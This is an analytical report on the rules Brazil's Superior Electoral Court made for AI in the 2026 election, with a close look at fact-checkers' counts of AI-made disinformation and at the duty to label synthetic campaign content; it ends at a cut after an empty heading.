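# Brazil's electoral court and its rules on artificial intelligence in the 2026 election

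## The court, its power to write election rules, and the 2026 amendment

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, or TSE) organises the country's national elections, writes the detailed rules for them and judges the resulting disputes. On 2 March 2026 the court amended its standing resolution on election advertising to regulate in far more detail what candidates, parties, social networks and chatbot companies may do with artificial intelligence. Brazilians voted under those rules seven months later. *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026), published by the public news agency Agência Brasil, lists the offices at stake as president, governor, senator and federal, state and district representative.

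### Why judges run Brazil's elections

Brazil put judges in charge of its elections in 1932 to curb fraud. Under the Old Republic, the regime of 1889 to 1930, Brazilians widely suspected politicians of rigging the vote, and ending the fraud was much of the rationale for the revolution of 1930. The electoral lawyer Fernando Neisser gave this history in Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*. In countries on the traditional French model, the legislature organises elections. The Brazilian reformers thought that legislators had too direct an interest in the outcome, while unelected judges seemed more impartial. So they gave the new electoral courts the power both to organise elections and to settle disputes about them.

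Each state has a regional electoral court (TRE), and the TSE sits above them all. Three of the TSE's seven members come from the Supreme Federal Court, the constitutional court, and two from the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for ordinary federal law. The president of the Republic appoints the other two, both lawyers, from lists the Supreme Court draws up. Members serve no longer than four years, and the composition changes every two. Neisser admits that this turnover makes the case law less steady, but thinks it is justified because it keeps power from becoming entrenched.

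The TSE's resolutions set out in advance whether a presidential candidate's campaign video needs a label. If a rival objects to the video, the rival files a complaint (*representação*, the fast ordinary action against irregular advertising) and the TSE decides it. In a race for governor, the regional court would decide first. The TSE also runs the electronic voting system and announces the totals. A losing presidential candidate therefore faces the same institution over the rules, the complaints and the count, which is awkward when the dispute is about the TSE itself. The main advantage of this arrangement is speed. Neisser estimates that electoral judges can have content taken offline in an hour or two, while an ordinary court might need a month.

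### The legal basis, and its limits

A TSE resolution ranks below a statute and must be authorized by one. The 2026 amendment, *Resolução nº 23.755*, is based on three provisions. Article 23, item IX, of the Electoral Code empowers the court to issue the instructions it thinks fit for carrying out the Code. Under Article 57-J of Law 9.504 of 1997, the general statute on elections, the court regulates the law's articles on internet advertising in line with the technology in use at each election. Article 105 of the same law requires the court to issue its instructions by 5 March of the election year, after hearing the political parties in public, and bars it from restricting rights or setting penalties other than those in the law.

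Because of the early March deadline, the court writes its rules before it knows who the registered candidates will be. Election advertising (*propaganda eleitoral*, communication meant to win votes for a candidate or turn voters against one) is lawful only from 16 August.

The limit on the court's power is harder to enforce. In Neisser's version, the court may fill in the practical detail of a law but may not invent penalties, crimes or other wrongs that the law does not contain. The court has formally kept within this limit by applying existing penalties to new conduct. Since 2024, for instance, its rules have treated a campaign's use of a banned deepfake as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, for which politicians could already lose their registration or mandate under older statutes. One can read this either as applying existing law to a new tool or as creating a new offence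 with an existing penalty.

The TSE makes its rules in the form of a lawsuit. The 2026 amendment has a docket number, a rapporteur (the judge who drafts the text and argues for it) and a claim value of zero reais. The only interested party is the TSE, and the Electoral Prosecutor-General takes part as guardian of the law. The docket dates from 2019, and the court has used it for successive changes to the same resolution.

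### From the 2019 resolution to the 2026 amendment

The AI rules are part of TSE Resolution 23.610 of 18 December 2019 (the advertising resolution), which covers election advertising in general, including leaflets, motorcades and free broadcasting time. On 27 February 2024, in time for that year's municipal elections, the TSE added detailed provisions on AI through its *Resolução nº 23.732* (the 2024 amendment), for which Justice Cármen Lúcia was rapporteur.

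The 2024 amendment added Articles 9-B to 9-H to the advertising resolution. Campaigns had to label synthetic content, meaning images, sound or video that AI generates or alters, and could not use deepfakes at all to help or harm a candidate. Providers, the companies that run social networks, messaging services and other internet applications, took on a duty of care over political content. They also became jointly liable if they failed to remove certain material immediately during the election period.

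The 2026 amendment kept this framework and added to it. Some changes are only a few words long. For example, the labelling duty now covers AI "or equivalent technology", presumably so that a campaign cannot avoid it by disputing what counts as AI. Other changes apply to companies that the earlier text barely covered, especially chatbot providers.

The court left the article on deepfakes unchanged. Coura, Liz and Gomes, three members of the Brazilian academy of electoral and political law, had urged the court to change it, arguing that the resolution treats similar situations inconsistently. Deepfakes used to start from an existing video, but generative AI can now produce similar results without one, so the legal distinction between "deepfake" and other AI content no longer reflects a difference in what viewers see. The TSE did not narrow the legal meaning of "deepfake" until 1 September 2026,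 about two weeks into the campaign.

Congress had passed no general law on AI. Bill 2.338 of 2023, which would create one, had cleared the Senate and was waiting in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week and said any vote would depend on agreement with the Senate, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). The deputy in charge of the bill, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting his report. By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described companies as having no general AI regulation while facing immediate, severe demands from the TSE. On 1 October, three days before the first round, the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37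 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

### How the court made the 2026 text

Cármen Lúcia, who was president of the TSE, set up a working group on 15 December 2025 and put her vice-president, Nunes Marques, in charge of revising the court's standing resolutions for the general election. The group drew on the court's technical units, its programme against disinformation, its racial-equality commission, its observatory on women's political rights and a liaison with the national data-protection authority. The regional courts submitted suggestions through an online system. The court published a draft and held public hearings on it from 3 to 5 February 2026, including a session on advertising on 4 February. It held a separate hearing in Belém for Indigenous peoples, the first of its kind.

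The draft on advertising drew 326 contributions, the second-highest number for any of the resolutions under revision. The TSE listed the written ones in a 232-page table, with each proposer's justification and the rapporteur's decision. The table marks each suggestion as accepted, partly accepted or refused but doesn't explain why, so readers have to infer the court's reasons from the final text.

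One contributor proposed a new opening article defining electoral disinformation as the deliberate or plainly negligent spreading of content that is demonstrably false or gravely out of context and apt to damage public confidence in the voting system, the suffrage or the electoral institutions. The article would have required judges to find a concrete potential for harm and to interpret the penalties narrowly. The contributor argued that a definition would provide legal certainty, since judges could otherwise stretch the concept. The rapporteur rejected the proposal, and judges continued to use the resolution's older formula, "notoriously untrue or gravely decontextualised" facts, which gives them more discretion.

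Another proposal would have made companies that supply AI generators jointly liable for deepfakes people make with their tools, unless the company could show that it had acted diligently and within a reasonable time to make the content unavailable. The proposer cited the growing influence of synthetic audio and video in elections. The rapporteur also rejected this proposal, although the final text does forbid these companies from doing a few things, including producing sexual images of candidates.

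In a third case, the draft applied the election law's chapter on internet advertising (Articles 57-A to 57-J) to *intra-party* advertising, in which would-be candidates court their own party's delegates before the nominating convention. A contributor objected that this made no sense because Article 57-A allows advertising only after 15 August, when the conventions are over, and Article 57-B lets any private person join in, which would allow early campaigning (election advertising before the permitted date). The contributor asked for the chapter to apply only "where compatible" and for the reference to Article 57-A to be removed. The table lists this request as partly accepted, and the adopted text starts at Article 57-C and applies "where applicable". The court rejected a request from a second contributor, who made much the same complaint but wanted the general reference deleted.

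A few of the 326 contributions were probably not actual proposals. For example, the table includes a request from the national association of broadcasters for a speaking slot at the hearings, which the court marked "not accepted".

Nunes Marques presented the amendment on 2 March. He denied that it was a package for threatening and punishing the people who contest elections. He argued that campaigning in the "real world" is immune to algorithms and to the manipulation common online, and so deserves more freedom. The amendment therefore also protects leafleting in streets, parks and squares and spontaneous political speech in universities before the campaign opens, even as it tightens the rules for AI.

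He credited the prosecutors and every member of the court with contributions, and three justices in particular with the idea of a compliance plan, in which each provider must tell the TSE how it will meet its duties. The court let campaigns keep using AI content with a label, except for deepfakes and in the last days before the vote. It could have been stricter and allowed AI only for technical improvements to picture and sound, which have been exempt from labelling since 2024.

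Nobody objected when Cármen Lúcia asked whether anyone disagreed. The seven who voted were Cármen Lúcia, Nunes Marques and André Mendonça from the Supreme Court, Antonio Carlos Ferreira and Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva from the Superior Court of Justice, and the lawyers Estela Aranha and Floriano de Azevedo Marques. The court published the text two days later as one of 14 resolutions, one day before the statutory deadline.

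### The objection that a court is legislating

Complaints that the TSE makes law are older than its AI rules. Brasil de Fato reported that in October 2022 the prosecutor-general of the Republic, Augusto Aras, asked the Supreme Court to strike down parts of a resolution that the TSE had passed the day before, late in that year's campaign. The resolution let the TSE's president order platforms to remove copies of content that the full court had already condemned, without a new request from a party or prosecutors. The Supreme Court declined to suspend the resolution, but this may not fully reassure critics, because three of its justices sit on the TSE at any time.

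The objection is stronger for AI, because there is less statute for the court's rules to rest on. Ana Paula de Barcellos, a law professor at Rio de Janeiro State University, told Courthouse News that it is "quite reasonable" for a resolution to spell out what a law already contains, such as letting funds for women's campaigns pay for the candidates' security. She called AI in campaigns "largely uncharted territory", since no explicit legal provision deals with it. João Victor Archegas, of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio, thought that direct duties on AI companies turned the TSE into a regulator of digital platforms. He added that a company can hardly build a separate version of its model for a few months of campaigning, so a rule about elections may end up changing the product more generally.

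Defenders of the court first cite statute. Neisser traces its wider authority over digital matters to a reform that Congress passed in 2009, in recognition that technology changes faster than legislation. A speaker at a 2026 hearing in the Senado Federal went further, describing the TSE's regulatory power as covering the entire electoral process. Taken alone, Article 57-J seems to support the rules that bind campaigns, because how a party labels a video or when it may post one is a question about internet advertising, which Congress delegated to the court. The article gives weaker support to the chatbot rule, because a company whose software answers a voter's private question is not advertising in any ordinary sense. A ban on giving the answer also looks a lot like the restriction of rights that Article 105 prohibits.

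The other argument for the court's rules is that somebody had to act. The free-expression organisation Artigo 19 (2026) expected AI to add to older problems in the 2026 elections, such as disinformation and the algorithmic targeting of political messages, and thought that together they could deepen distrust of electoral institutions. Ulisses Alves da Conceição, who chairs a bar association commission on AI, wrote in Correio Braziliense (2025), while the court was preparing its draft, that the lack of a specific law cannot excuse inaction in the face of concrete threats to the democratic process, but that the constitution limits what the TSE may regulate. On this view, a general framework for AI is for the legislature to write. The stalled bill explains the urgency but does not enlarge the court's powers. Its passage through one house is evidence that the legislature is still deciding, not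 that it has left the matter to judges.

Another question was whether foreign companies would obey. Archegas said the real challenge "has not even begun". Neisser noted that the electoral courts had had memorandums of understanding with the big social networks since 2018 but had no comparable agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He did not expect one in time for the 2026 vote. Barcellos was less worried because the courts can always act against the parties and candidates, who are in Brazil.

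### Who applied the rules, and who won

In April the court elected Nunes Marques to succeed Cármen Lúcia, the president who had proclaimed the vote in March. According to Mac Cord (2026), in *Nunes Marques no comando das eleições*, she brought the handover forward because waiting until 3 July would have left the new leadership only about 100 days before the election. Nunes Marques took office on 12 May, with Mendonça as vice-president. Correio da Manhã (2026) reported that the ceremony was attended by both Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the sitting president, and his main rival, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro. Flávio's father, the former president Jair Bolsonaro, had named both Nunes Marques and Mendonça to the Supreme Court. Cármen Lúcia's seat went to Justice Dias Toffoli on 9 June, according to IstoÉ's *Dias Toffoli assume TSE e promete soberania do voto eleitoral* (2026). The masthead of the TSE's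 *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026), dated 31 July, lists Nunes Marques and Mendonça at the head of the court, so Nunes Marques, who had drafted the AI rules, was in charge of applying them when advertising became lawful in August.

In the first round, on 4 October, Flávio Bolsonaro of the Liberal Party won about 47% of the valid votes and Lula of the Workers' Party won roughly 45%. Neither had the majority needed to win outright, so they met in a runoff on 25 October. Lula won by 51.79% to 48.21% with 99.99% of the votes counted, according to the official tally in Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). Bolsonaro refused to recognise the result and called for its annulment, after an evening that PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026)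 described as chaotic at some polling places.

### What the 2026 amendment added

- Nobody may publish, repost or boost (pay a platform to promote) new AI content that uses a candidate's or public figure's image, voice or statements from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, even with a label.
- Providers of AI systems may not rank or recommend candidates or parties, even when a user asks.
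- The same providers may not create or alter sexual or nude images of candidates, or write election advertising that amounts to political violence against women.
- Platforms that sell boosting must give advertisers a field in which to declare their use of AI.
- Joint liability now also covers AI content that breaches the resolution's bans, copies of posts that an electoral court has already ordered down, and political violence against women.
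- Providers must remove some content without waiting for a judge, including false or technically unfounded attacks on the integrity of the voting system.
- A judge may make the accused prove that AI content is lawful, where proving manipulation would be too hard for the accuser.
- Electoral courts may sign agreements with universities and other bodies for expert help with digital evidence.
- Courts may order the removal of fake or automated profiles that repeatedly commit electoral crimes or spread falsehoods about the electoral process.
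- Providers must draw up a compliance plan with measurable indicators and deadlines.

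## How much false content was made with AI: the 308% figure

On 5 February 2026, the last day of the TSE's public hearings on its draft rules, the Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa reported that AI-made false content had grown by 308% between 2024 and 2025. The figure comes from Lupa's first *Panorama da Desinformação no Brasil* (Overview of Disinformation in Brazil), a planned annual report. The court had already released its draft, so the figure cannot have prompted the AI rules, although the judges could have known of it when they voted in March. The figure describes Lupa's own work well enough, but it is much weaker evidence of how much AI-made false content Brazilians came across.

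### The arithmetic

Lupa found 39 AI-made items in 2024 and 159 in 2025, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). That is an increase of 120 items, or 308%, which makes the 2025 count about 4.1 times the 2024 count. "More than triples" is true but understates the increase, probably because someone read an increase *of* 308% as an increase *to* 308%.

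AI items made up 4.6% of Lupa's checks in 2024 and 25% in 2025. Agência Brasil does not give the totals, but the percentages imply about 848 checks in 2024 and 636 in 2025. Checks that did not involve AI fell by about 40%, from roughly 810 to 480. If they had stayed at the 2024 level, the 159 AI items in 2025 would have been about 16% of Lupa's checks. The increase in AI items therefore explains a bit over half of the rise in their share, and the drop in other checks explains the rest.

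Lupa also found that AI, used mainly for digital scams in 2024, such as deepfakes of celebrities advertising fraudulent websites, became a political weapon in 2025. The share of AI items with an ideological bias rose from 33% to almost 45%, or from about 13 items to about 71. The other AI items also more than tripled, from about 26 to 88. They accounted for about half of the growth and were still the majority in 2025. The 71 ideological items, about six a month, are the relevant figure for a debate about election rules.

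More than three-quarters of the AI content in 2025 used the image or voice of well-known people, mostly political leaders. Lupa counted 36 items targeting President Lula, 33 targeting former president Jair Bolsonaro and 30 targeting Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice. The counts for Lula and Bolsonaro are too close for either camp to make a strong case that it was the main victim. The three counts total 99, well above the roughly 71 ideological items. Some items may feature two of the men, and some may not be political, since a scammer can also use a president's face to sell something.

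### What a fact-checker's archive can measure

Lupa counts only what its staff chose to examine. Each item counts once, regardless of how many copies circulated, how many people saw it or whether it changed anyone's vote.

An item is counted only if somebody notices it, an editor thinks it worth checking, and the checker recognises that it was made with AI. Any of these steps can change from one year to the next, so the count can change even if the amount of fake content stays the same.

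Some of the growth in AI items may reflect Lupa's interest in scams, which often use deepfakes of celebrities. Scams made up 55 of Lupa's 809 checks in 2024 (6.8%) and 37 of 198 in the first months of 2025 (18.7%), according to *Enfrentando deepfakes*, a set of slides by Natália Leal, Lupa's executive director. The slides also present *Será que é golpe?* ("Could it be a scam?"), Lupa's public repository of online financial fraud. Building the repository gives Lupa a reason to check more scams. Leal does not break down the scams by whether they used AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth this explains.

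Changes in how well checkers recognize AI-made content can bias the trend in either direction. If checkers had better tools and were more suspicious in 2025, they would have caught kinds of fakes that they missed in 2024, and the growth would look larger than it was. But the generators also improved, so more fakes may have passed as genuine in 2025, which would hide growth.

The electoral calendar also affects the comparison, because Brazil held municipal elections in 2024 and none in 2025. A campaign gives fact-checkers more work unrelated to AI, such as candidates' statistics and clips out of context, which raises the total and lowers the AI share. This may be why Lupa did about 210 fewer checks in 2025. One would expect more political fakes in an election year, so the calendar should have lowered the count of AI items in 2025. The count rose anyway, which supports a real increase. But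 2025 was also eventful in politics. The Supreme Court tried and convicted Jair Bolsonaro over an attempted coup, with Moraes as rapporteur, which probably helps to explain why both men rank so high among the targets.

The figures on platforms have the same weakness. WhatsApp's part in spreading misinformation fell from almost 90% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, while the short-video networks Kwai and TikTok became more important. Lupa warns against concluding that there was less false content on WhatsApp, and interprets the change as misinformation spreading across more platforms. That may well be right, but the figures also depend on where Lupa can look. WhatsApp messages are private, so a fact-checker mostly sees the ones that users pass on, whereas it can search public networks directly. Lupa built LupaScan to do this by monitoring several platforms and transcribing video. If Lupa searches TikTok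 more than before, it will find more false content there.

### Lupa's earlier count for 2024

Leal's slides also contain a count of AI items, as of May 2025, and it does not quite match the one in the *Panorama*.

| Period | Source | AI items | All checks | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Leal | 34 | 809 | 4.2% |
| 2024 | *Panorama* | 39 | about 848 (implied) | 4.6% |
| January–April 2025 | Leal | 35 | 198 | 17.7% |
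| All of 2025 | *Panorama* | 159 | about 636 (implied) | 25% |
| May–December 2025 | By subtraction | 124 | about 438 | about 28% |

Lupa must have revised both numbers for 2024, because 39 items out of 809 would be 4.8%. Neither Leal nor Agência Brasil explains the change. Lupa may have gone back to old items and recognised AI in five more of them, or it may have widened its definition of a check. The implied total rose by 39, exactly the number of AI items, which could reflect someone counting those items twice. But because of rounding, the true total could be from about 839 to 857, so the match may be a coincidence.

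The revision changes the headline percentage more than the overall finding. With 34 items as the base, the increase would have been 368%. Because a difference of five items moves the result by 60 percentage points, the data support nothing more precise than "roughly fourfold". Chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise. If the items are treated as independent random events, the 95% interval for the growth runs from just under threefold to almost sixfold. That interval does not account for changes in what Lupa looked for, which are a bigger concern than chance.

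According to one slide, the proportion of AI-made items grew tenfold from 2024 to 2025. That figure compares only January to April of each year, when the number of items rose from 4 to 35, almost ninefold. The proportion would have risen tenfold if Lupa did about 226 checks in those months of 2024, which is plausible. The increase is so much larger than the annual one because almost all of the AI items of 2024 came after April. For May to December, growth was closer to fourfold. AI items became more common during 2025, rising from about 9 a month to more than 15, but year-on-year growth slowed.

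### Other evidence from before the campaign

Much of the other evidence also comes from Lupa or people who work with it, so agreement between the sources is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

In April 2026 Lupa published *The Impact of AI on Global Fact-Checking*, a study of 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages. The checks came from Google's Fact Check Explorer, which indexes the work of many fact-checking organisations. The number that identified AI-made falsehoods rose from 160 in 2023 to 578 in 2025, with another 205 by March 2026, as Ferreira reported in *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns* (2026). About 1,051 of the cases (81.2%) date from January 2024 to March 2026, and subtracting the 2025 and 2026 figures leaves roughly 268 for 2024. So the international count slightly more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, while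 Lupa's own count quadrupled. If the first quarter of 2026 was typical, the year would have about 820 cases, some 40% more than 2025.

AI fakes may have spread faster in Brazil than elsewhere, but the two counts may not be comparable. The study contains only 111 cases in Portuguese from all fact-checkers and all years, while Lupa alone had reported 198 in 2024 and 2025. Either the index misses many of Lupa's checks or the study used a narrower definition of an AI case.

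Cristina Tardáguila, Lupa's founder, told Ferreira that fact-checkers label the vast majority of what they analyse as false or misleading, and that AI "has rarely been designed to promote truthful content". The first statement gives little support to the second, because fact-checkers choose content that looks suspicious. People don't send them honest uses of AI, such as a campaign jingle with a synthetic voice.

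Pesquisa FAPESP's *IA contra fake news* (2026) cites the 308% figure alongside the experience of Recod.ai, an artificial-intelligence laboratory at the State University of Campinas. The laboratory received 20 videos to analyse in all of 2025 and examined about 10 in the first months of 2026, which its coordinator, Anderson Rocha, saw as an apparent increase. But these numbers are very small, and many of the videos may have had nothing to do with Brazil. They came through Witness, an international human-rights organisation, and the two that the magazine describes showed an explosion in the Israeli port of Haifa and a speech by the president of Lebanon. Journalists turn to a laboratory when they cannot settle a case themselves, so the requests are better evidence of an increase in difficult cases than of an increase in fakes.

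In a guide to AI and elections for journalists, ITS Rio, the Institute for Technology and Society, concluded that the mass use of deepfakes predicted for the 2024 municipal elections did not happen, and that officials and fact-checkers could still verify the ones that did circulate. Most of the disinformation took older forms: content out of context, misleading cuts of real video, and lies about the voting process and the people who run it. This fits Lupa's 4.6% for the same year. The 308% increase therefore starts from a year in which AI played a minor role, and it is easier to quadruple a small number.

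Lupa's report on election falsehoods from 2016 to 2026, *Anatomia da Desinformação Eleitoral*, was published on 27 July 2026 and deals mainly with what politicians themselves say. According to the newspaper O Popular, only 34% of the statements Lupa checked over five election cycles were entirely true. *60% das falas de políticos checadas mostram algum grau de distorção* (César, 2026) reports that 60% contained some distortion. Because Lupa chose which statements to check, neither figure estimates how often politicians lie. The report also found that politicians were moving away from outright invention and towards distorting true material through omissions, exaggeration, selective cuts and bad comparisons. Politicians can do all of this without AI, and a rule on synthetic content would not cover most of it. These findings are compatible with the *Panorama*, because anonymous users can fabricate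 more video even as candidates fabricate fewer facts.

Surveys can measure what the public thinks it has seen, which these counts leave out. Cetic.br's *Information Integrity* (2026), from the research centre of the body that manages Brazil's .br internet domain, asked internet users in 2025 about their contact with deepfakes. Their answers do not depend on what a fact-checker selects, but they do depend on what respondents can recognise. Respondents will not report deepfakes that fooled them and will report real videos they wrongly suspect. The survey therefore also asked them to classify claims about the environment, health and technology, some from AI and some from people, and compared their scores with their confidence in their own judgement. Leal was among the outside experts who helped validate the survey's indicators and method.

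### Counts from the campaign itself

For the 2026 campaign, Lupa set up VigIA, a project with Recod.ai to find political content made with AI. Researchers ran suspicious images and videos through three detection tools and assessed the results themselves. By 28 September, six weeks into the campaign, they had collected 1,941 suspicious items and analysed 972, of which 920 involved AI, as Bezerra reported in *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições* (2026).

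VigIA's 920 items are not directly comparable with the 159 that the *Panorama* recorded for 2025. The *Panorama* counted false items among Lupa's ordinary fact-checks, while VigIA searched for AI content of any kind, true or false, including advertising that campaigns had properly labelled. The most common purpose of the VigIA items, in 414 cases (45%), was to promote a candidate. About a quarter were attacks, and a similar share were humour or satire.

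VigIA classified 554 of the 920 items as deepfakes, meaning they made a real person appear to say or do something they never did. Candidates and parties posted only 29 of these, which are not necessarily violations because the TSE's legal definition is narrower. Other users, many of them anonymous, posted the remaining 525. Official campaign accounts posted about 225 of the 920 AI items (24.5%), so deepfakes made up about 13% of the campaigns' AI items and about 76% of everyone else's.

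Of the 920 items, 549 (about 60%) did not disclose the use of AI, and 75 of those came from candidates or parties. Campaigns left about a third of their AI content unlabelled, compared with about two-thirds for everyone else. Beatriz Farrugia, the researcher responsible for the study, thought the predominance of ordinary users made the rules harder to enforce, because it is difficult to identify who is behind an anonymous account.

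Lula appeared most often in all the counts, including the *Panorama*. A survey reported in Jornal de Brasília's *Lula foi alvo de 1 em cada 4 conteúdos com IA* (2026) found that he was the target of one in four AI items in the months before the campaign, with Flávio Bolsonaro second. In VigIA's September data, Lula appeared in 379 items, or 41%, and Flávio Bolsonaro in 190. Of the items with Lula, 39% were humour or satire and 34% were attacks, while 40% of those with Flávio Bolsonaro supported his candidacy.

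The sources also agree somewhat on what a typical fake looks like. VigIA often found fake news reports attributed to real journalists and fake celebrity endorsements of candidates. *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026), by the Mexican fact-checker Verificado, reports that false endorsements were the most frequent use of AI in the campaign and puts the views of such deepfakes in the millions. View counts are more informative than post counts because a few popular videos can reach more people than hundreds of obscure ones, but they do not show how many viewers believed the endorsements.

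VigIA's total had risen to 1,423 by 24 October, the day before the runoff, with 54% unlabelled, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). A month after the vote it was 2,563, with 57% unlabelled, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil’s Election Flooded With AI Fakes* (2026), which also reported that deepfakes had risen sharply in the runoff. Much of the increase in the total may come from the researchers working through a backlog. On 28 September they still had 969 suspicious items to analyse, and if 95% of those also turned out to involve AI, they would account for more than half of the 1,643 items that VigIA added by late November. The backlog is a less likely explanation for the rise in deepfakes during the runoff if Lupa sorted the posts by date of publication. A real rise would not be surprising, with the presidential race down to two candidates and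 three weeks to go.

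## Synthetic content and the duty to label it

A Brazilian campaign may use AI-made pictures, voices and video in its advertising if it tells voters they are AI-made, but it may not use deepfakes or new AI content around voting day. Article 9-B of the advertising resolution sets this rule, and most of the article's wording still comes from the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024).

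### What triggers the duty

The duty applies when election advertising, in any form, contains "multimedia synthetic content" generated with AI or an equivalent technology to create, replace, omit, merge or superimpose images or sounds, or to change their speed. The duty depends on the technique, whatever its effect on the viewer. A campaign that uses AI to put a sunset behind its candidate has the same duty as one that uses it to show the candidate in a city he never visited.

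One contributor to the 2026 consultation proposed limiting the duty to content that could simulate a situation, fact or statement that never existed, or mislead voters about truth, authorship or context. The contributor argued that AI had become routine in audiovisual work, including simple tasks that could not confuse anybody. The TSE rejected the proposal. It had some merit, since voters who see notices on harmless images will probably stop reading them, but it would have left each campaign to decide whether its own video was misleading. Under the current rule, an opponent mostly has to show that AI made the picture.

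The words "or equivalent technology", which the TSE added in 2026, make the boundary less clear. An ordinary video editor can slow down a clip without AI. An opponent could argue that the editor is "equivalent" whenever it produces the same result as AI, in which case almost every campaign video would need a label. The court probably did not mean that, but it did not define the term.

During the campaign, whoever is responsible for the advertising must label it. Article 3-C extends this duty to political content published outside the campaign period, where it binds the people and entities responsible for creating and publishing the content, as well as providers to the extent the rules apply to them. An agency that makes a video in May for a would-be candidate may therefore be responsible for labelling it, along with the client.

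A complaint before the TSE in August 2026 concerned a video from this earlier period. Its caption praised Lula on public security and linked his opponents to militias. The account had about 727,000 followers, and the video had drawn 30,600 views and 283 shares. The complainant alleged that the video was negative early campaigning and that it was made with AI but not clearly labeled. Combining the two charges makes sense for an accuser, because the missing label is a breach even if the judge considers the message legitimate criticism.

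### What the notice must contain, and where it goes

The notice must tell voters that the content was fabricated or manipulated and which technology the campaign used. It must be explicit, prominent and accessible. Its position depends on the format:

| Format | Position of the notice |
|---|---|
| Audio | At the start |
| Still image | As a label (watermark), and in the audio description |
| Video, with or without sound | At the start, as a label, and in the audio description |
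| Print | On each page or face that uses the AI content |

Audio description is a spoken account of an image for people who cannot see it, so an image with audio description needs more than a watermark.

The resolution sets no standard wording, minimum size or minimum duration for labels. A foundation of forensic examiners proposed the fixed phrase "GERADO POR IA" (made by AI), with a further notice wherever AI had altered an identifiable person's voice or image. It also asked that the TSE be able to set the contrast, size and position of labels. The TSE rejected these proposals, along with another contributor's request that the notice stay visible or audible for the whole broadcast, so a radio listener who tunes in a few seconds late may never hear that the voice is synthetic.

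The duty to name the technology is also vague. The contributor who wanted a continuous notice considered a general mention of "AI" insufficient and wanted campaigns to name the tool, as in "voice generated by artificial intelligence" followed by the name of the platform. Naming the tool would have helped investigators trace how a campaign made a piece, but it would have meant little to most voters. The court rejected the proposal, which suggests that "AI" is enough, although a judge could still read the article more strictly.

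Supporters can also remove a label before forwarding content, by cropping a watermark out of an image or cutting the first seconds from a video. The forensic foundation suggested that campaigns embed a lasting mark in the file where technically possible, for example with C2PA, an open standard for recording a file's origin and edits. It also wanted the duty to inform to apply when someone republished the content. The court accepted neither proposal.

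If the label is missing, the provider must remove the content immediately, either on its own initiative or by court order. The removal clause cites the general duty to inform but not the paragraph on format. A campaign that puts its notice at the end of an audio clip could try to use this gap to avoid removal, but it would probably fail because a judge can find that a misplaced notice is not "prominent".

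### What needs no label

Article 9-B has three exceptions, all from 2024. Campaigns need no notice for adjustments that improve image or sound quality. They also need none for graphic elements of their visual identity, *vinhetas* (short opening or linking sequences) or logos. The third exception covers customary campaign marketing devices, and the article's only example is a montage that makes candidates and supporters seem to be together in a single photograph.

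Montages of this kind let a candidate for governor appear beside the party's presidential candidate without the two ever meeting. Voters are used to them, but "customary" is a flexible word, and one contributor warned the TSE that campaigns could use it to justify AI images of events that never took place. The proposed replacement would have limited the exception to authentic, existing photographs with no altered facial features, invented elements or simulated situations. The court marked the submission as partly accepted. It adopted the declaration field for advertisers but left the exception unchanged.

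### Chatbots and avatars that speak for a campaign

A campaign may use chatbots, avatars and other synthetic content to communicate with voters, subject to the same duty to inform. The TSE does not allow it to simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person under any circumstances, even with a label.

Suppose a party runs a messaging assistant that answers questions about its health policy. The assistant is lawful if it identifies itself as an automated system. It becomes unlawful if it answers as the candidate ("I grew up in this neighbourhood"), even under a banner that discloses the AI. The same applies to an avatar of a popular former president that chats with voters, but not to an invented cartoon guide. A campaign that breaks either rule can lose the whole communication service rather than a single post.

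This rule covers a campaign's own tools. Companies that make public chatbots such as ChatGPT have different duties and must not let the chatbots recommend candidates.

### The field for declaring AI in paid advertising

Since the 2026 amendment, providers that sell boosting for political content must give advertisers a field to declare the use of AI, but the advertisement itself must still carry a notice.

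*Inteligência Artificial*, Meta's guide to the 2026 election for Facebook and Instagram, explains how advertisers label synthetic content. The advertiser selects the category for social issues, elections or politics, then marks any digitally created or altered media. Meta shows the label "Informação de IA" (AI information) near the line identifying the payer or the election advertising, and records the declaration in its public Ad Library. If Meta finds that an advertiser is not following its labelling rules, it refuses the advertisement and may penalise repeated breaches.

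Meta asks advertisers to declare only photorealistic images and video and realistic audio, while the court's labeling duty under Article 9-B is not limited to realistic content. A campaign that boosts an AI-made cartoon of a rival may therefore have nothing to declare to Meta but still have to notify voters. Meta's "AI information" label also falls short of the notice the court requires, because it does not make clear that the content is fabricated or manipulated. According to Meta's guide, the duty to inform remains with the advertiser.

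The field covers only paid posts. Another proposal would have required all users to declare AI use when uploading content, and platforms to detect synthetic media automatically and preserve its digital watermarks. The TSE marked the proposal as partly accepted, but the final text has no general requirement to declare AI use at upload. For unpaid posts, Meta may add its label automatically when it detects AI, including AI from other companies' tools, so whether viewers see that label depends on how good the detection is.

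### The definition applied to examples

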